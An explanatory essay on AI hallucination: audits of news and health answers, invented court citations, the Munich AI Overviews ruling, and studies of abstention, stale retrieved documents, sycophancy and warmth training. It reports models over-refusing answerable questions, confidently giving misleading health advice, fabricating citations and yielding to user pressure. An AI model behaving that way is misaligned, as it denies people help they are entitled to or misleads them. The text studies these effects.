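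The 2025 audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Fewer than half of the answers with a significant problem contained a major inaccuracy, so the 45% isn't a hallucination rate. An answer could fail because it left out context that a reader needed, even if everything in it was true. Later models may do better or worse.

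An audit of health answers in *BMJ Open* used a similarly broad standard. According to The Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?*, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five subjects. They classed 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. Because this standard depends on what a reader might do, it can cover both false claims and true claims presented with misleading balance.

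The researchers deliberately chose subjects prone to misinformation and worded questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the questions weren't typical of everyday use. The chatbots performed poorly on these questions, but that doesn't show that half of all health answers are dangerous. The chatbots also answered confidently and seldom added caveats, so readers could tell little from the wording about which answers were good.

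### Invented citations in court

In court, an opposing lawyer has the means and a strong motive to check a citation. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that didn't exist. The judge attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis then imported the text of the fake case and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. The databases removed the text within a few days.

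Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Its categories include fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases. In practice, "hallucination" here therefore covers whatever a judge finds wrong after comparing a filing with the legal record, regardless of how confident the model was.

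The table combines the list's own total from the end of May 2026 with figures from UNC Law Library, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), American Legal Blogger and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases worldwide | Cases in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Not given |
| Around 1 June 2026 | 1,522 | 1,058 |
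| 9 June 2026 | 1,598 | Not given |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

The figure of 1,598 is a worldwide total, though it is sometimes reported as a US one. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, while others recorded fines, warnings or orders to explain.

### Why a count isn't an error rate

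The number of known cases tripled in about ten months, but this doesn't mean models became three times as likely to invent a citation. The count depends on at least four things, which can move in different directions: how many filings involve AI, how often those filings contain a false citation, how often somebody notices, and whether the court writes about it in a decision that Charlotin finds.

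| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with a false citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a false citation | 200 | 400 |
| Share that courts catch and report | 10% | 25% |
| Cases on the list | 20 | 100 |

The list grows fivefold even though the error rate halves. Nobody knows the real values for the first three rows. UNC Law Library makes the same point about detection, noting that the public sees only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. The count also depends on how the cases are collected. In early June, Lexis had attached a warning about suspected AI citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases.

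Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 civil cases were pending in the US federal courts in 2025. The roughly 720 federal cases on the list equal about 0.1% of that number, but this percentage is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because the list covers several years, one case can involve many filings, and most of those filings may not have involved AI.

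The list can't be used to rank users or products either. ChatGPT appears most often in the entries for US lawyers, but only 117 of the 587 entries name any tool, and ChatGPT may also have the most users. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Lawyers at these firms may have fewer colleagues to check a brief, use AI more, or file a large share of all briefs.

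Calculating a hallucination rate requires knowing how many questions were asked. Magesh and colleagues knew this number, so their 2025 study, which UNC Law Library cites, could report that AI legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The court list is still useful because it shows that false citations get past people with a professional duty to check them, and it records what happens afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, for example, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

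Princeton CITP adds that a lower rate wouldn't necessarily reduce the courts' workload. Newer models produce more citations per document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to verify.

### The Munich ruling

False statements can also harm people who never asked the chatbot anything. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (case 26 O 869/26). A summary had wrongly linked a publishing business to subscription scams and shifting company names. PPC Land reports that the injunction concerned claims about two companies in the same media group. DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) dates the ruling to Friday 12 June, which seems to be a mistake because The Decoder reported it on 9 June.

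The main issue was whether Google was responsible for the statement from the start. German law usually treats a search engine as an indirect participant, which becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sets out why the court treated AI Overviews differently:

1. A list of search results points to other people's statements. An overview combines material from several pages into a new text, which may contain claims that none of them made.
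2. Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own.
3. Courts had spared search engines a general duty to monitor results because the internet would be unusable without search. Users can manage without the overviews, since the links already let them find what they need.
4. Google couldn't avoid liability by arguing that users should verify the answer. The overview read as complete in itself and carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable.

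According to The Decoder (2026), Google responded that overviews can occasionally miss context or misinterpret pages, as ordinary search can, and that people can "dig deeper and verify". The experiments on citations give the court's position some support, because people often trust a reference without opening it.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It temporarily bars Google from repeating specific false claims about specific companies. It doesn't ban AI Overviews, estimate how often they are wrong or settle the law for all of Germany. Other German courts have ruled similarly. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and a higher court in Hamm based a comparable duty on unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give a more authoritative answer.

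Liability for false claims wouldn't help the traveller to Aldermere if an overview recommended the 17:05, because every statement in it would be true.

### Has AI stopped hallucinating?

In February 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". Taken literally, this is false. In the tests described earlier, even the models with the lowest error rates gave some wrong answers, and courts have continued to find invented citations.

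The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* acknowledges that he may have meant "significantly less", or rarely enough that people barely notice. That weaker claim is more plausible, at least for common questions, but it depends on how many errors a particular use can tolerate. An error rate that doesn't bother someone planning a holiday could be unacceptable in a hospital. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia profits when companies buy more computing power for AI.

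Huang had earlier been more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports that he thought people still couldn't fully trust AI's best answers. He hoped more computation would make those answers fully trustworthy.

People who call the problem lasting make different claims. Shao expects hallucinations to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token, though they could still become very rare. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that current systems are "plausibility engines", not "truth engines". He is concerned that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction and completed tasks. That would be a reason to change the training, but it wouldn't prove that no training could work.

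The Decoder writes that even OpenAI has admitted that hallucinations will probably never go away. This leaves out the reply from Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, that a model can decline to answer instead of hallucinating.

Sources also use "hallucination" to mean different things. Axios contrasts obvious hallucinations, which are easy to catch, with false answers that sound convincing. Kim and colleagues use the word for the convincing falsehoods. Huang's claim is closer to the truth for the newest models if "hallucination" means only glaring inventions, such as a court case that doesn't exist, than if it also covers every misreported source.

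Huang suggested a more demanding test in earlier remarks quoted in *More computing power required*. He said that users still had to decide whether an answer was "hallucinated or not hallucinated", and that the goal was an answer they could largely trust. Only 21% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll trusted AI information most of the time, so most people evidently think they still have to make that decision.

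## Whether reducing falsehoods makes answers more useful

A more accurate chatbot would give users less to check. But some methods that reduce false statements also make a model withhold true ones or accept corrections more slowly. Most don't improve an answer like the 17:05, which was already true.

### Declining to answer more often

The best level of caution differs between users. In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, a 70% chance on each of another 40, and a 30% chance on each of the remaining 20.

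Someone checking whether two drugs are safe together gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one. "I don't know" scores 0, because they then phone a pharmacist. Someone collecting ideas for articles about unusual local festivals also gains 1 point from a right answer, but loses only 0.1 from an invented festival because they look up every suggestion.

| The model answers if its chance of being right is | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Total for drug questions | Total for festival ideas |
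|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 72 | 28 | 0 | −208 | 69.2 |
| At least 50% | 66 | 14 | 20 | −74 | 64.6 |
| At least 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 18 | 37.8 |

The strictest threshold makes the model worth using for drug questions, but it removes nearly half of the value for festival ideas.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, measured how many right answers real models lose this way. They studied TruthRL, a training method that scores a right answer 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1. Across nine combinations of models and question sets, they looked at the questions that models declined after this training. Before it, the same models had got about 84% of those questions wrong and 16% right. At that rate, a model that declined 27 of every 100 questions would avoid about 23 wrong answers and lose about four right ones.

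Other models leave far more questions unanswered. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a HalluLens result in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the answerable ones. Models also abstain for reasons largely unrelated to uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to a question made models abstain needlessly. They chose the extra option just as often when it was an irrelevant word such as "Triangular".

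A fixed level of caution can't suit both the drug questions and the festival questions. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL models answered about the same share of questions when retrained with different rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that changing this reward effectively controls how often models answer.

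Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training models only to answer correctly, then using a separate program to withhold answers below an adjustable confidence threshold. The second step matters because *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and left many hallucinations. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the two-step method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The larger benefit is that a medical service and a writing tool could use the same model with different thresholds.

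A model that always answers can still avoid falsehoods by saying less. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods for reducing hallucination in models that process images, and found that lower hallucination scores often came with less informative output. For example, a caption that says only "a street" may contain no false details, but it could omit roadworks that a blind user needs to know about.

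### Reasoning and self-checking

Extra reasoning helps with tasks like counting letters, but in HalluHard it also tended to make replies longer. Suppose each claim in a ten-claim answer has a 4% chance of being false, so the answer has 0.4 errors on average. If more reasoning halves that chance but the answer grows to 25 claims, the average rises to 0.5 errors.

Length isn't harmful in itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that error rates on questions with checkable answers fell by 0.32 percentage points for every extra 100 characters. Those characters may go towards explaining one answer rather than adding more claims.

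Another way to check a model's answer is to have it answer several times and compare the results. When Zhang and colleagues chose which answers to withhold using semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, about 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59% when they used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Comparing several answers therefore withholds fewer right answers for each wrong one it catches. But the check misses a poor fit if the model repeats it, just as it misses a repeated falsehood. If a model recommends the 17:05 in all ten samples, the agreement counts in the answer's favour, even if that time doesn't suit the user.

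### When a retrieved document is out of date

A retrieved document can correct a mistake a model learned in training, but a bad one can replace correct knowledge with a mistake. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the patient's heart still pumped well, but later guidance moved away from this.

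The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers asked each question without a document and kept only those the model answered correctly.
2. They asked again, adding a short statement of the old advice from a real source.
3. They counted how many of the correct answers became wrong.

When the prompt gave only the old advice and its year, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a newer model.

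The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they can use retrieved evidence but are poor at judging whether it still applies. Giving them the dates helped only a little. If the prompt said when the old advice had stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested, and a large Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Software that ranked documents partly by recency reduced the problem by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

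Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that the models could already answer, so these results don't show that retrieval does more harm than good. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly from memory and 98% with a current document. With an outdated document, it loses 37% of its right answers and corrects none of its wrong ones. Retrieval then improves its overall accuracy unless more than about 52% of the documents are outdated. For a model that answers 95% correctly from memory, the limit is only about 8%, so developers of more accurate models need to be more careful about what their models retrieve.

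Retrieval helps an answer meet a person's needs only if the system looks up the right information. For a traveller who can't use stairs, a live timetable would confirm that the 17:05 train is running, but the system would also have to look up whether platform 4 has a lift.

### Resisting pressure and accepting corrections

Training a model not to give in to users can also make it resist them when they are right. If the traveller says that the departure board shows the 16:42 on a different platform, the model should change its answer.

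In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two behaviours separately in four small open models. When a model's first answer was correct, the simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one. The researchers then trained the models either only to resist the unsupported objections or to resist them and also accept good evidence. The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B.

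| Questions | Resistance only: gives in to pressure | Resistance only: accepts evidence | Both: gives in to pressure | Both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

In fact-checking, training for resistance alone reduced the model's acceptance of valid corrections more than it improved its resistance to pressure. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the model improved in both respects on obscure facts. Training for both goals helped, but across the four models it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best before training, gave in more often on all four question sets after training for resistance alone.

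Ma and colleagues found a possible reason: the model components that drive the two kinds of change overlap substantially, so weakening one kind can weaken the other. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours better. A test of sycophancy should also include users who are right.

### Training for warmth

A friendly tone can make advice easier to accept, especially for someone who is upset. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training models to be friendlier also makes them less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the content, then trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

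The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in its main analysis is 7.43 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than training in general, caused the extra errors.

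Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenge that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and added a control with the chatbot's original replies. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across their three models.

| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
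|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on warm replies did about as much harm as training on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the mismatch between long conversations and short test questions. This doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study did so well. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have caused more general damage and hidden any separate effect of tone.

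Shi and colleagues' results also don't rule out an effect of warmth. When they used training examples that matched the tests, warmth barely affected Llama's factual scores, but all three models did worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A version that was warm only in emotional conversations did better on that test in every case. Their sycophancy test could hardly detect a further decline, because the original models resisted the user's view less than 7% of the time.

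Warmth improved some answers. With the larger training set, it raised Llama's score for replies to people seeking counselling from 3.47 to 4.28, although GPT-4o, rather than the people seeking help, gave the scores. Matching tone to the request therefore seems more promising than making a model uniformly warm or cold.

### Asking before answering

A clarifying question can prevent a maladapted output, but it takes some of the user's time. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds to answer and taking the wrong train would delay the traveller by an hour. Asking whether she can use stairs is worthwhile if her reply would change the recommendation more than about once in 180 times. If someone wants a rhyme for a birthday card and can reject a bad one in ten seconds, a 20-second question is never worthwhile.

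LHAW found that letting models ask questions raised benchmark scores, but those scores don't show whether people would put up with the questions. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI tool for policy and development research, participants suggested something similar, that the system help them refine a query it couldn't answer. One considered "I don't know" half of the answer they wanted, while another threatened to switch to Google if the system said it too often.

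### Tests on users

Most of the evidence so far, including the studies of warmth, outdated documents and resistance to pressure, is about models' answers rather than what people do with them. Researchers have tested more directly what happens when a model declines to answer or expresses doubt.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions each. One group received AI advice every time. The other group's AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, and participants were told in the instructions that it gave advice only when doing so would help. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option.

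| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among everyone else wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Exploratory results suggest that the self-rated experts also made better decisions.

The AI abstained at random and all its advice was sound. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a selective adviser, but it did not test whether abstaining when uncertain improves advice. In the group that always got advice, the AI recommended an equally good alternative on two of the earlier decisions, whatever the person had chosen. This may have irritated confident participants and made abstention look better.

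Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction instead of decisions. They showed 599 people a series of true answers, false answers and refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Participants had little to lose from a false answer because the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone asking whether two drugs are safe to take together might rank the replies differently.

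The closest evidence on sycophancy is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which the less flattering chatbot improved people's decisions more. The experiment compared two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how the training methods Ma and colleagues studied would affect users.

### Whether one remedy can serve both aims

Expressing uncertainty honestly seems to be the best way to reduce the harm from falsehoods while keeping answers useful. In the example of drugs and festivals, a developer had to choose one threshold for everybody, but no single threshold gives both users their best result. If the model instead gives every answer and states its confidence accurately, the person checking drugs can ignore anything below 90% and score 18, while the person collecting festivals can use every suggestion and score 69.2.

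Some experiments with people support this. In one by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants answered more medical questions correctly when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI gave wrong advice without a useful warning. Access to that advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. The experiments didn't test whether hedging the advice would have prevented this.

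A model can express doubt about whether an answer suits the user, as well as about whether it is true. "The 17:05, if you can manage stairs" takes the traveller a second to read and gives her the detail she needs. Ordinary calibration would only indicate how likely the train is to exist.

One argument that reducing falsehoods conflicts with making answers useful is that people rate false answers above refusals. In Nahar and colleagues' study, answers scored about 1.9 points more than refusals on average, and true answers scored about 0.75 more than false ones, so a false answer scored roughly 1.6 points more than a refusal. Unlike ordinary accuracy tests, such ratings would encourage a model trained on them to guess even when it had no chance of being right.

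*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that the same ability to go beyond the training data produces both original ideas and falsehoods, so no single configuration suits both medicine and brainstorming. Experimental evidence for this link is mixed. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that methods that reduce hallucination generally suppress creativity, but found that some increased the variety of a model's ideas while others reduced it.

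Much of the conflict between cautious and adventurous users comes from giving them the same fixed setting. Developers could avoid this by having the model state its confidence or by letting users adjust how confident it must be before it answers. The conflict over rewards is harder to remove, because even if a developer trains a model to admit doubt, people may prefer a rival that sounds sure.
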